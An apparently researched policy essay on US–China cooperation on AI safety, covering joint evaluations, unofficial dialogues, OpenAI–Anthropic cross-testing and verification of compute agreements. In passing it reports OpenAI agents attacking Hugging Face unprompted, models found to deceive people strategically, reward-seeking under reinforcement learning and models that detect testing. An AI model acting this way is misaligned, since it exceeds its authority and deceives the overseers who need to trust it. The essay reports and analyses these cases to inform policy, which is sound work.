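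Adversaries also cooperate to make each other more predictable. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to photograph it. They could use only certified sensors with a fixed resolution, and the country being observed could inspect the aircraft first or insist on supplying its own. A government that can see that its neighbour is not massing troops has less reason to mobilise. The treaty reduced suspicion for years, but suspicion eventually grew too strong for it to survive. The United States left in 2020, after accusing Russia of breaking the treaty's terms, and Russia left in 2021.

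Finally, rivals pool their money and skills when a project is too expensive for one country. The United States and Russia run the International Space Station with other partners. Several rival powers are also building the ITER fusion reactor together, though it is nine years behind schedule and private companies may overtake it. Sharing costs is the weakest of the four reasons for the United States and China to cooperate on AI safety, since each can pay for its own research. They have much more to gain from preventing accidents and misuse that would harm both.

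### Four risks of joint safety research

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish two forms of cooperation. In coordination, the parties agree on a view or a goal and then act separately. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union did this in Seoul in 2024, when they declared a shared intention to guide AI for good. In collaboration, the parties do the work together, as the American and British AI safety institutes did when they tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release.

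Coordination can be valuable if it changes what countries do at home. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. China punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of genes that children inherit, and set up a national ethics committee. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, reports that many of China's rules now match European and American ones, at least on paper. These changes did not require Americans to inspect Chinese laboratories. International pressure probably helped, but China had its own reasons to act after the scandal.

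Joint work on AI safety carries risks of its own, and Bucknall and colleagues describe four:

1. The research could make AI more capable in general, including in dangerous ways. Developers first used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the better ones, partly to make models safer. It also made them much more useful.
2. The research could help the rival more than oneself, which matters most to the country that is ahead.
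3. It could expose secrets about something other than AI. To estimate how badly an AI cyberattack would damage a power grid, for example, researchers need to know the grid's weak points.
4. It could give a partner an opening to do harm, such as hiding a back door in software that both sides will use.

They consider how these risks apply to four areas of research. Verification covers methods for checking claims about AI systems, chips and data centres. Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for reporting incidents or for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Infrastructure is the software and computing power that safety researchers use. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves.

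| Area | Makes AI more capable in general | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

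Protocols are the safest to share because they mostly contain common knowledge. Two governments can agree on what counts as an AI incident, and how quickly to report one, without access to any AI model. The main danger is political, since countries and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese actors have done this with telecommunications standards, but they consider it the exception.

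Verification is fairly safe because it confirms or refutes a claim that one side has already made. Checking a developer's statement that it trained a model on a particular set of data reveals much less than finding out from scratch what data it used. The parties can agree in advance on what to check, as the members of Open Skies agreed on the resolution of their cameras.

The remaining risks come from the equipment. Researchers who design a device to check AI chips may need to know how those chips work, and inspectors in a data centre may notice its security systems. A partner could also build a flaw into the equipment and later use it to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

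Infrastructure is riskier to share because it has other uses. For example, a computer cluster that runs safety experiments can also train a more powerful model. A cluster shared by the United States and China would also undermine export controls by giving Chinese researchers access to restricted chips. Software for running tests is a much easier place to start, and Britain and Singapore have already made theirs public.

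These ratings are judgements, and Bucknall and colleagues do not estimate how much good each kind of cooperation would do. The safest work may also be the least useful, because neither side learns anything new from a protocol that only records common knowledge. Such a protocol can still be valuable if it changes behaviour. If one developer reports accidents and another does not, a shared rule may prevent more harm than a new discovery would.

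The areas also overlap, and the choice of subject can matter more than the area. Among evaluations, for example, a joint test of whether models can break into military networks would reveal many secrets, while a joint test of whether they make up facts would reveal few.

### A joint test for biological weapons knowledge

The Foreign Affairs essay describes a kind of study that American and Chinese scientists could use to find out whether a new model would help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. Researchers recruit people with different levels of expertise and have them carry out a harmless task that stands in for a dangerous one in a secure laboratory. Some participants get help from the model, and the others use only published literature. If the group with the model works faster or makes fewer mistakes, the model may also help someone who wants to build a weapon.

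The study would not directly make any model more capable, but good test questions can also be used to train models, as RAND points out about tests of cyberattack skills. A developer that wanted its model to know more about pathogens could train it on the questions until it passed.

The study could help one side more than the other, because testers have to get the best performance they can from a model. Telling earlier models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks, and developers later built this into their products. The side with better techniques like this would reveal them to the other. A weapons programme could also use a reliable score to check whether its own model was improving.

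The risk to secrets is greater. Choosing the tasks requires knowing which steps in making a pathogen are hardest, and the people who know this best often work in biodefence. A rival could learn from their choices what they know and which attacks they are least ready to stop.

A partner with access to an unreleased model could also misuse it by saving its answers for distillation, or by looking for ways around its safeguards and not reporting them. Bucknall and colleagues think someone would probably notice. The problem affects the two countries differently, because Americans can download most of the best Chinese models and test them without asking, as CAISI did with Kimi K3, whereas Chinese scientists would need an American company's permission to test its closed models.

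The scientists can avoid most of these risks by sharing the study's design but not its contents. They could agree on how to secure the laboratory, which harmless tasks make good substitutes, how many people to recruit and how to compare the two groups. Each country would then test its own models with its own questions and tell the other only whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* recommends this approach for testing in general. For safeguards, it recommends discussing only tools outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous answers.

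In Bucknall's terms, the scientists have moved from collaboration to coordination by turning an evaluation into a protocol. Each side now has to believe the other's report. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has called for countries to explore recognising each other's test results. Governments that distrust each other would first need a way to verify those results.

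### Unofficial dialogues

The best-known unofficial talks on the subject are the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Four computer scientists started them in 2023: Yoshua Bengio from Canada, Stuart Russell from the United States, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from China. The group has since met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, usually ending with a joint statement. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, compares the Venice meeting with the Cold War conferences of scientists that began at Pugwash.

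In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on "red lines" for AI systems. Silicon UK reported that these forbid a system from copying or improving itself without explicit human approval, seeking undue power, substantially helping anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. OpenAI's agents came close to crossing the last red line in 2026, when they attacked Hugging Face without being told to. The scientists had no way to enforce the red lines, but a government that wants a list of forbidden behaviour can start with this one, which both Chinese and Western experts have signed.

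At the 2026 meeting in London, the scientists warned that within a year AI would give people with minimal technical skill some of the cyberattack abilities of states, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They warned that biological misuse would follow soon after. By October an open-weight Chinese model could turn browser fixes into working attacks, which fits the warning about cyberattacks. Adversaries can easily discuss terrorists and criminals because neither side has to accuse the other.

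The dialogues' influence is hard to measure. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), an account of the Venice meeting, quotes a claim that many governments, including China's, have drawn on the statements when writing policy. That claim comes from within the project and may overstate its influence. But Yao and Zhang are prominent enough in China that officials there are likely to hear their views.

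Other unofficial talks include security specialists. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue held four meetings between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025, according to CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Such talks can also maintain a relationship when governments neglect it. Ten years ago the United States and China jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Their rivalry has since derailed official contact on the subject, but in July 2026 the American organisation NTI and two Chinese bodies brought together experts from both countries at the centre. If the governments want to cooperate again, they will have people who already know each other. RAND considers such relationships important in the history of the nuclear locks.

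### Joint reports and Chinese safety research

Scientists from rival countries have also written reports together. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), more than 100 experts reviewed the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what dangers it poses and how to reduce them. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the experts had the final say over the text. Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the report the largest global collaboration on AI safety so far. Bucknall and colleagues count such reviews among the protocols, since the experts work from published research and have no secrets to exchange, but warn that governments could still put political pressure on the text.

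The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) lists the safety research that its contributors think most needs doing. Its planning committee included Russell, Bengio, Zhang and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, with Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, all writing in a personal capacity.

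Casper and Mindermann compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information because a crash frightens every airline's passengers. They say that a company or country would lose little or nothing by sharing much of what its safety researchers learn. They are more optimistic about evaluations than Bucknall and colleagues, and list some risk evaluations among the subjects rivals could cooperate on.

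The comparison with aircraft makers is limited because regulators can ground Boeing's and Airbus's planes, and neither company expects the other to use a safer plane against it. A list of research priorities also doesn't commit anyone to doing the research. But people from companies that accuse each other of theft have agreed on open problems, including how to test a model that can detect when it is being tested.

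China has more to contribute to such work than it did a few years ago. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, many from 11 research groups. Concordia's 2026 report found that output was still growing fast. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models for seven kinds of severe risk. It found biological and chemical risks in most of them, and signs that several would deceive people strategically. American developers had reported similar problems, so scientists on both sides can discuss them without first having to agree that they exist.

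More research has not reduced every danger. According to headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse were improving by May 2026, but safety against loss of control had stalled. In August, the headlines reported that Concordia's risk indices had risen several times over as multiple models crossed a key threshold. Many leading Chinese developers still publish no safety results, so Chinese companies may benefit more from adopting known methods than from joint research on new ones.

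### Cooperation between OpenAI and Anthropic

Rival companies in the same country can cooperate more closely than rival states because courts can enforce their contracts. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and each company switched off some of its outer safeguards for the tests. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude models to help with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's o3 generally behaved at least as well as Claude. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and made more mistakes.

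The tests carried few of the risks Bucknall describes, because neither company handed over the model itself or its training methods. Each company gained an outsider's view of its model, which is useful because a developer that overlooks a fault when building a model may also overlook it when designing tests. The companies still remained rivals. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, but said that access for safety tests would continue.

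In December 2026, researchers from both companies worked with Apollo Research and Redwood Research on *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues). The paper gives a mathematical account of why some traits spread during reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for success. For a fixed amount of computing power, it predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work on many kinds of task, such as pursuing the reward itself, whatever the developer wanted. The theory reveals no product secrets, but a better understanding of training could also help developers build stronger models, including Chinese developers, who can read the paper too.

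On 5 December the two companies published a joint statement on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Their models had found weaknesses, which the companies had reported to the US government. The companies said these posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. This was coordination because each company protects its own findings and models.

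Such findings would be much harder to share with China. A weakness in common encryption endangers both Chinese and American banks, so both countries have a reason to repair it. But until they do, a country that knows about the weakness may be able to read the other's messages, which tempts it to keep quiet. The four risks do not quite capture this temptation. Bucknall and colleagues ask what a country might lose by cooperating, but here it would also give up a way to spy on its rival.

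### Whether safety research helps the rival

RAND makes the strongest case against technical cooperation with China. Developers can use human feedback to teach a model Communist Party ideology as well as respect for freedom. Safety researchers studying the inner workings of models have sometimes found ways to make them more efficient, which is especially useful to developers who are short of chips. Safety research could also make Chinese AI more reliable, which might encourage the Chinese military to use it more widely, perhaps before it was reliable enough.

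The *Singapore Consensus* inadvertently supports this argument. Casper and Mindermann write that doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents are holding back their use, so safety research also promotes innovation. They mean this to encourage companies, but an American official who fears that China will adopt AI faster than the United States could take it as a reason to keep such research at home.

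Armstrong's race model helps to show when sharing is worthwhile. Suppose the United States has a 70% chance of finishing first and its AI would be safe with a probability of 0.8, while Chinese AI would be safe with a probability of 0.6. Sharing a method raises the Chinese figure to 0.7. If the method also speeds up Chinese developers, the American chance of winning falls to 65%. The average results for the United States, on a scale where its own safe victory is worth 1 and disaster 0, are:

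| US enmity (e) | No sharing | Sharing a method that also speeds China up | Sharing a method that only makes Chinese AI safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.704 | 0.716 | 0.728 |
| 0.8 | 0.596 | 0.569 | 0.602 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds generally. A method that only makes the rival safer is worth sharing at any enmity below 1, while one that also helps the rival win is worth sharing only if enmity is low enough, below about 0.4 in this example. Governments that regard each other as adversaries therefore have more reason than friendly ones to choose carefully what they share, but not a reason to share nothing.

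One reply to RAND is that China's skilled researchers will discover most safety methods anyway. RAND partly agrees, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. This argument has become more persuasive since RAND made it in January 2025, because AI does a growing share of AI research. Faster progress also leaves Chinese developers less time to find safety methods themselves before they build systems that need them.

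Past cooperation between the United States and China supports arguments both for and against more of it. American companies' joint ventures in China helped a future rival's technology industry grow. But the United States also benefited from research done there. In 2015, a team led by Kaiming He at Microsoft's research laboratory in China introduced deep residual networks, a way of building much deeper neural networks that developers everywhere adopted.

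RAND proposes concentrating on less technical subjects, such as risk management, danger thresholds and incident reporting. The United States might learn more than it taught. When RAND wrote, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, which Americans were still discussing. Keeping to these subjects addresses most of the worry about leaking technology, but a rival could still take more risks because it feels safer.

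Others suspect that safety cooperation is a cover for something else. Americans may think that China wants to gather technical knowledge or get export controls lifted, while Chinese officials fear that the United States will use safety as another reason to hold China back. In July, Xi Jinping called for human control of AI and also warned against "overstretching the national security concept", The Korea Times reported.

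Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues that cooperation can exist alongside competition. The Chinese version, published by Tsinghua CISS, proposes that the two governments start by cooperating against misuse, for instance by listing the kinds of infrastructure that nobody should attack with AI or by working together against fraud. It also cites reports that an open-weight Chinese model from Zhipu helped contain the OpenAI agent that had broken into Hugging Face.

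Xiao considers the obstacles more political than technical, and asks both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before they talk. American sceptics could see that request as proof that China values the talks mainly as a way to weaken export controls, while Chinese sceptics could see new restrictions on the eve of talks as proof that the United States wants only to contain China. In The Korea Times, Thorbecke proposes keeping the subjects apart, so that neither side trades concessions on chips or tariffs for promises about safety. Each government could then judge proposed joint research by what it would reveal and which dangers it would reduce.

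## Verifying an agreement between parties that distrust each other

In September 2026 David Sacks argued against making a deal with China to slow AI development because "we don't have trust and we can't verify". According to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), he was contrasting China with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Sacks had stepped down as the White House's AI czar in May, but CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* says he is still a key adviser to President Trump. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*, from May, he called talks with Beijing worth exploring, although he expected limited results.

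Distrust is a poor reason to refuse an agreement, because governments that trusted each other would have little need to verify one. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of their nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mutual distrust. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a workable pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, but not trust. Each side only has to be confident enough that the other is also constrained.

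The distrust is mutual. Before Trump and Xi met in September, a Chinese social media account linked to state media wrote that serious talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules bind its own companies. That writer and Sacks both want proof, and whether anyone can supply it depends on what inspectors can see.

### What inspectors would have to check

Most plans for verification start with chips, which are harder to hide than ideas. A frontier model needs thousands of them, a building to hold them and a great deal of electricity. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes one such plan, called Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and start again in 2040. Barnett outlines a similar system that bans training runs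 above a set amount of computing power.

Checking such an agreement would involve five steps:

1. Each country declares its large data centres and the chips in them.
2. Inspectors visit the sites, count the chips and compare the totals with manufacturers' records.
3. Auditors check whether the chips are training new models or only running existing ones.
4. Both countries confine large training runs to audited sites, so that a large run anywhere else is a violation.
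5. Each country searches for data centres that the other has not declared.

| Step | What exists in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring computing power | Sales records, and public tracking of the largest data centres | An exchange of lists between the two governments |
| Counting chips | Site visits to enforce export controls, with the host government's help | Visits by a rival's inspectors, and chips that report their own location |
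| Auditing data centres | Early prototypes, and security features in some Nvidia chips | Tools that can withstand tampering by a state |
| Confining large training runs | Nothing between rivals | An agreed limit and a way to enforce it |
| Finding hidden sites | Satellites and ordinary espionage | Reliable totals of smuggled and unrecorded chips |

The audit is the least developed step. The think tank IFP describes four technologies for it. Meters could record how much power a data centre draws, which indicates what kind of work it is doing. Secure parts inside chips could confirm how the owner has used the chips. Auditors could rerun a small sample of the work and see whether the results match. An AI inspector could read a company's secret files, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then have its memory of the files erased. IFP considers none of these mature, and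 reports that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on the problem.

Confining training to audited sites makes sense because training needs far more chips than running the finished model. Barnett estimates that training takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running the model takes only a few. But developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold. A model that needs 100,000 chips today might need about 33,000 of the same chips next year at the lowest estimate, or fewer than 2,000 at the highest. The chip limit would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to visit ever smaller sites. Barnett therefore wants the agreement to restrict some research too, perhaps with regular interviews of researchers, although these restrictions would be harder to check than the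 number of chips.

Hidden chips are already a problem. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China differ by more than a million, over ten times what a very large training run needs. Inspectors could verify every declared site and still miss a secret project. IFP wants intelligence agencies to look for undeclared sites with satellite images, infrared sensors, intercepted messages and chip sales records. This needs no permission from China, so it could begin before any agreement.

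Sacks is therefore right that nobody can yet verify a precise speed limit on AI. His objection is weaker against a cruder agreement. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, rival countries could switch off their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm that the machines have no power. That requires little new technology, but both countries would lose the use of their existing AI, which neither is likely to accept unless it is very frightened.

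### What inspections give away

Arms control is rare, although two countries that agreed to build fewer weapons could both save money. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this mainly to the monitoring it requires. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure a country is complying, but not so much that they endanger its security. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* explains that information that confirms compliance can also reveal a country's other capabilities, or targets for an attack.

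President Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies proposal ran into this problem. According to War on the Rocks, Soviet security depended on hiding how weak the country was, so letting American aircraft photograph its territory would have given the Americans an intelligence windfall. The Soviet Union therefore had a reason to refuse even if it planned no attack.

China is in a similar position with chips. A full list of its data centres would show an attacker where to aim, as an American list would. But some of the chips in those data centres are there in breach of US export controls, and an honest count would help American officials find the smugglers. China might hide those chips only to protect its supply, but inspectors who found them could not easily tell whether it was also cheating on safety. The United States could promise not to act on what the count revealed, but that would mean forgiving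 violations of its own rules. It can still ask for a count while keeping its export controls, but the controls make an honest count less likely.

Tools that reveal only one fact would make verification easier. For example, a meter could show whether a data centre is training a large model without revealing which model or for whom. Both countries would still have to trust the meter, and each would be suspicious of a device the other had designed.

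### Measuring each other's bombs in 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union once dealt with a similar suspicion by testing the instruments together. In 1974 they agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, but for years they disputed how to measure the size of a test. American scientists estimated the size of Soviet tests from the waves they sent through the ground. Rock at the main Soviet site carried those waves better than rock in Nevada did, so Soviet explosions could look larger than they were. American officials accused the Soviet Union of breaking the limit.

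In August 1988 Soviet scientists set up instruments at an American nuclear test in Nevada, and the next month American scientists did the same at a Soviet test in Kazakhstan. The Americans lowered a cable into the ground near the bomb and measured how fast the shock wave shortened it, which let them calculate the power of the explosion. Scientists could then compare the result with readings from distant seismic stations. Bucknall and colleagues credit this Joint Verification Experiment with helping progress on arms control agreements. In 1990 the two governments signed new rules for checking compliance with the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, and the treaty finally came into force.

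The experiment also shows how to limit what inspections reveal. Instruments placed that close to a bomb might pick up signals about its design, so the 1990 rules provided for devices to block those signals.

A joint test of AI verification might start with a small group of chips in each country. The hosts would run both permitted and forbidden jobs, and the visitors would try to tell them apart with meters that both sides had examined. Bucknall and colleagues rate such research as fairly safe to share, and think both sides are more likely to trust methods they develop together.

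AI is harder to measure, though. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground whatever the host does, whereas a data centre's operators might disguise a training run by changing how much power it draws. The two governments had also agreed on their limit 14 years before the experiment, while in 2026 the United States and China had no limit to check.

Better relations under Mikhail Gorbachev may have made the experiment possible. Jane Vaynman has studied why adversaries sometimes agree to intrusive inspections and sometimes to very little openness. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), her book argues that political upheaval inside a country, such as a change of leader, can open the way to arms control by making the country's future course uncertain. If she is right, a stable rivalry between two settled governments may be a poor setting for an agreement, however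 good the instruments are.

### How long a pause could last

Inspectors have to discover cheating early enough for the other country to respond. Gan's paper models a pause in which the United States and China, or any leader and follower, stop making AI more capable but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes development (a "breakout") and the leader discovers it in time, the leader can restart its own work before the follower overtakes it.

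In Gan's main example, the follower begins six months behind. It initially gets 81% of its progress from adopting the leader's discoveries and the rest from its own research. Once the leader stops, the follower has fewer discoveries left to adopt as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader has those 12 months to discover the breakout and respond.

This window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep installing chips. A follower that breaks out after two years has much more computing power than it had at the start, so it can catch up in 5.7 months even though the gap between the two countries' models has not changed.

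Gan then asks whether the countries would pay for enough monitoring to prevent a breakout. A shared pause is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, and a race is worth 1. A country that breaks out gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond. If the rival finds out in time, both return to racing and get 1. Cheating is therefore no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%, because a 32% chance of 1 and a 68% chance of 3.2 are together worth roughly 2.5.

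As the window gets shorter, inspectors must work faster to keep the chance of discovery at 32%, and the monitoring costs more:

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of monitoring to each country | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

By month 24, the pause is worth less than a race, so both countries would refuse to pay for monitoring. The pause loses its advantage at month 18.9, when the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, but if it costs twice as much, the countries never enter the agreement. A leader that needs two months to restart its programme can rely on the agreement only until month 10.9.

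Agreements between near-equals are harder to maintain. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months when the agreement begins, which is already below the critical window. If the two are also level in capability, any breakout puts the cheater ahead at once, so an agreement can work only if a small lead is of little use. In that case, the agreement can last until month 12.4 if a cheater needs a 12-month lead to gain a decisive advantage, but it cannot begin if a six-month lead is enough.

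The United States and China may be closer in computing power than Gan's main example assumes. In his model, research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so Epoch AI's estimate of a sixteenfold gap between the leading developers would give the Chinese side about a quarter of the American speed. The main example gives the follower 13% of the leader's speed. In a case where the follower has 27%, the agreement lasts until month 8.

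Export controls could therefore make a pause easier to hold by keeping China slower. Protecting American discoveries would help even more in Gan's example, where halving the rate at which they spread adds almost three months to the initial window. But a pause also keeps the follower in second place. If the leader expects to end a race with 55% of the control over the outcome instead of 50%, the follower has less to lose by cheating, and the last safe date moves up from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

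Gan chose the values of winning and losing, and the cost of monitoring, to illustrate the argument, and the dates are not forecasts. A 32% chance of discovery may deter a calculating government, but it leaves a cheater with a 68% chance of success. Cutting that chance to 10% would cost each country about 5.2 at the start, more than three times what it gains from pausing. The model also treats being overtaken, even temporarily, as a strategic defeat. In the main example, a leader that never detected the breakout would still reach the most advanced AI first after restarting on schedule.

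Deterrence also depends on the leader being willing to race again. When Gan sets the risk of catastrophe from a race at 80%, the leader would rather stay paused and lose its position. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring can deter it. The threat to race becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. Writing shared safety research into the agreement also helps, because pausing becomes more valuable to both if the follower matches the leader's safety work. In the main example, the agreement then lasts until month 25.5.

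### Preparing before anyone agrees

Gan counts time from the start of a pause, but some chances to verify one may disappear before then. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. He argues that governments should preserve the ability to restrain AI even if they do not want to restrain it yet. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will be the first that is too dangerous to exist, so governments that wait for a clear warning may get it too late.

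Once a dangerous model had been trained, an agreement would be harder to verify, and that change would be close to permanent. A government that deleted the model could not prove to its rival that no copy survived, because developers make many copies during training and the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Inspectors would then have to watch every group of chips able to run the model, a much bigger task than watching the sites that can train one.

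Barnett recommends building location trackers into new chips and making the chips work only if they report where they are. He would also have companies rent out computing power from large data centres instead of selling chips to many small buyers, and would keep chipmaking equipment away from countries unlikely to accept inspections. These measures would be much less burdensome than a pause, but they would look more threatening to China because most of them would also help the United States enforce its export controls. Under Barnett's more even-handed diplomatic proposal, the two countries would tell each other where their main data centres are and how capable their unreleased models have become.

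IFP wants to build the missing tools now, through a group of companies and government bodies led partly by CAISI. The group would provide chips for experiments and eventually build a data centre whose work outsiders could verify. In one proposed contest, teams would sign mock agreements about how to use their chips, and the organisers would reward teams that cheated without getting caught or proved that another team had cheated. The contest would expose the tools to something closer to a real adversary than a laboratory test does.

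IFP also wants the US government to use its official AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing very rapid progress and to prepare ways to verify compliance. According to the Trivium China Podcast, the new dialogue was due to begin in November 2026. Preparing verification would give the two countries' experts a reason to discuss instruments before their leaders had to decide whether to use them, as the nuclear scientists did in 1988. It would not commit either country to slowing down.

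The same IFP report recommends tighter chip controls and more spying on Chinese AI companies. These recommendations are compatible if the aim is to be ready for either a race or an agreement, but Chinese officials might still wonder which one the Americans were preparing for.

### One country binding itself

A country might try to reassure its adversary without waiting for a treaty. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They worry that China or Russia might start a war to prevent American dominance. In terms of Armstrong's race model, such reassurance would lower the rival's enmity by making an American victory less frightening.

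A public promise is easy to make. Breaking one normally damages a government's reputation, but a country that could dominate all the others might no longer care what they thought of it. The next president might also have different aims. Spending money to show good faith doesn't prove that a government is peaceful, because an aggressive one would gain even more from avoiding an early war. It would gladly spend as much and break its promise later.

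A deposit works better in principle. The United States could deposit valuable assets that it would lose if it attacked and get back if it did not. But the deposit would have to be worth more than world domination, and nobody has designed one that large.

Patell and Guest also discuss making an attack impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals. China would have to verify that every known American system lacked the dangerous ability or would refuse to use it, and that no secret system existed. The United States would also have to guarantee that a restrained model could not help build an unrestrained successor.

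Acting alone therefore still requires verification, and the checks may have to be more intrusive than those for a limit on training. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure whether AI can bring dominance, or whether the United States wants it, because such a rival needs less reassurance. Written limits on military use, regular talks, and rules in the documents that set out how a model should behave might together be enough to keep it from starting a war, though they would not convince a government that already expected the worst.

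### Whether inspections reduce hostility

Inspections limit what an adversary can do unnoticed, but they do not change its aims. American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile sites in 1988, and American and Russian inspectors continued for decades under later treaties. The visits made the rivalry safer but did not permanently end it, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the last of these treaties.

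Verification can correct a false belief that a rival is being careless. In Armstrong's model, evidence that a rival is being careful would let the leader take more precautions, even if it still disliked losing just as much.

NIPP (2026), a report from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, is more sceptical. It argues that hostile governments will not give up the capabilities they most need for their political goals. It also accuses the United States of keeping to agreements long after its opponents have stopped, because American officials avoid confronting violations to protect the negotiations. If that is right, better inspections would not help much, because Gan's deterrent works only if a government acts on what its inspectors find.

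Inspections can also increase suspicion when their results are uncertain. Suppose a method detects 32% of secret programmes but raises a false alarm in 10% of honest countries. After an alarm, a government that had thought there was a 5% chance of cheating should raise its estimate to about 14%, and one that had thought the chance was 50% should raise it to about 76%. If there is no alarm, the second government's estimate should fall only to about 43%. These numbers are invented, but they show why weak inspections can greatly alarm a suspicious government and do little to reassure it.

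Iraq shows how verification can fail when the parties distrust each other. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and it secretly destroyed many weapons and could not fully document the destruction. American officials took the gaps in the record as signs of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States led an invasion that found no stockpiles. American newspapers had also reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Iraq's government, which gave other countries a reason to distrust inspectors.

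A secretive government can look guilty even when it has kept its promises. According to the Trivium China Podcast, China's handling of COVID-19 suggests that Beijing would respond to a major AI security incident by withholding information. American officials could easily mistake that secrecy for an attempt to hide a banned project.

Governments can reduce this danger by letting inspectors watch them shut down a project or dismantle equipment, and by agreeing in advance how to ask about a suspicious finding. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created a commission where each could privately ask the other for an explanation before accusing it in public.

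## Whether rivalry has blocked official cooperation between the United States and China

The United States and China have no such commission for AI. Their officials first held talks on AI in May 2024 and did not hold a second round until September 2026. Since then they have agreed to set up a regular dialogue and an incident channel, and to keep people involved in major military operations. Hostile acts have continued alongside these steps.

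| Date | Cooperation | Hostility |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First official AI talks, in Geneva (14 May) | The United States announces higher tariffs on Chinese goods, including chips (14 May) |
| November–December 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi agree that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons (16 November) | The United States tightens its chip controls (2 December) |
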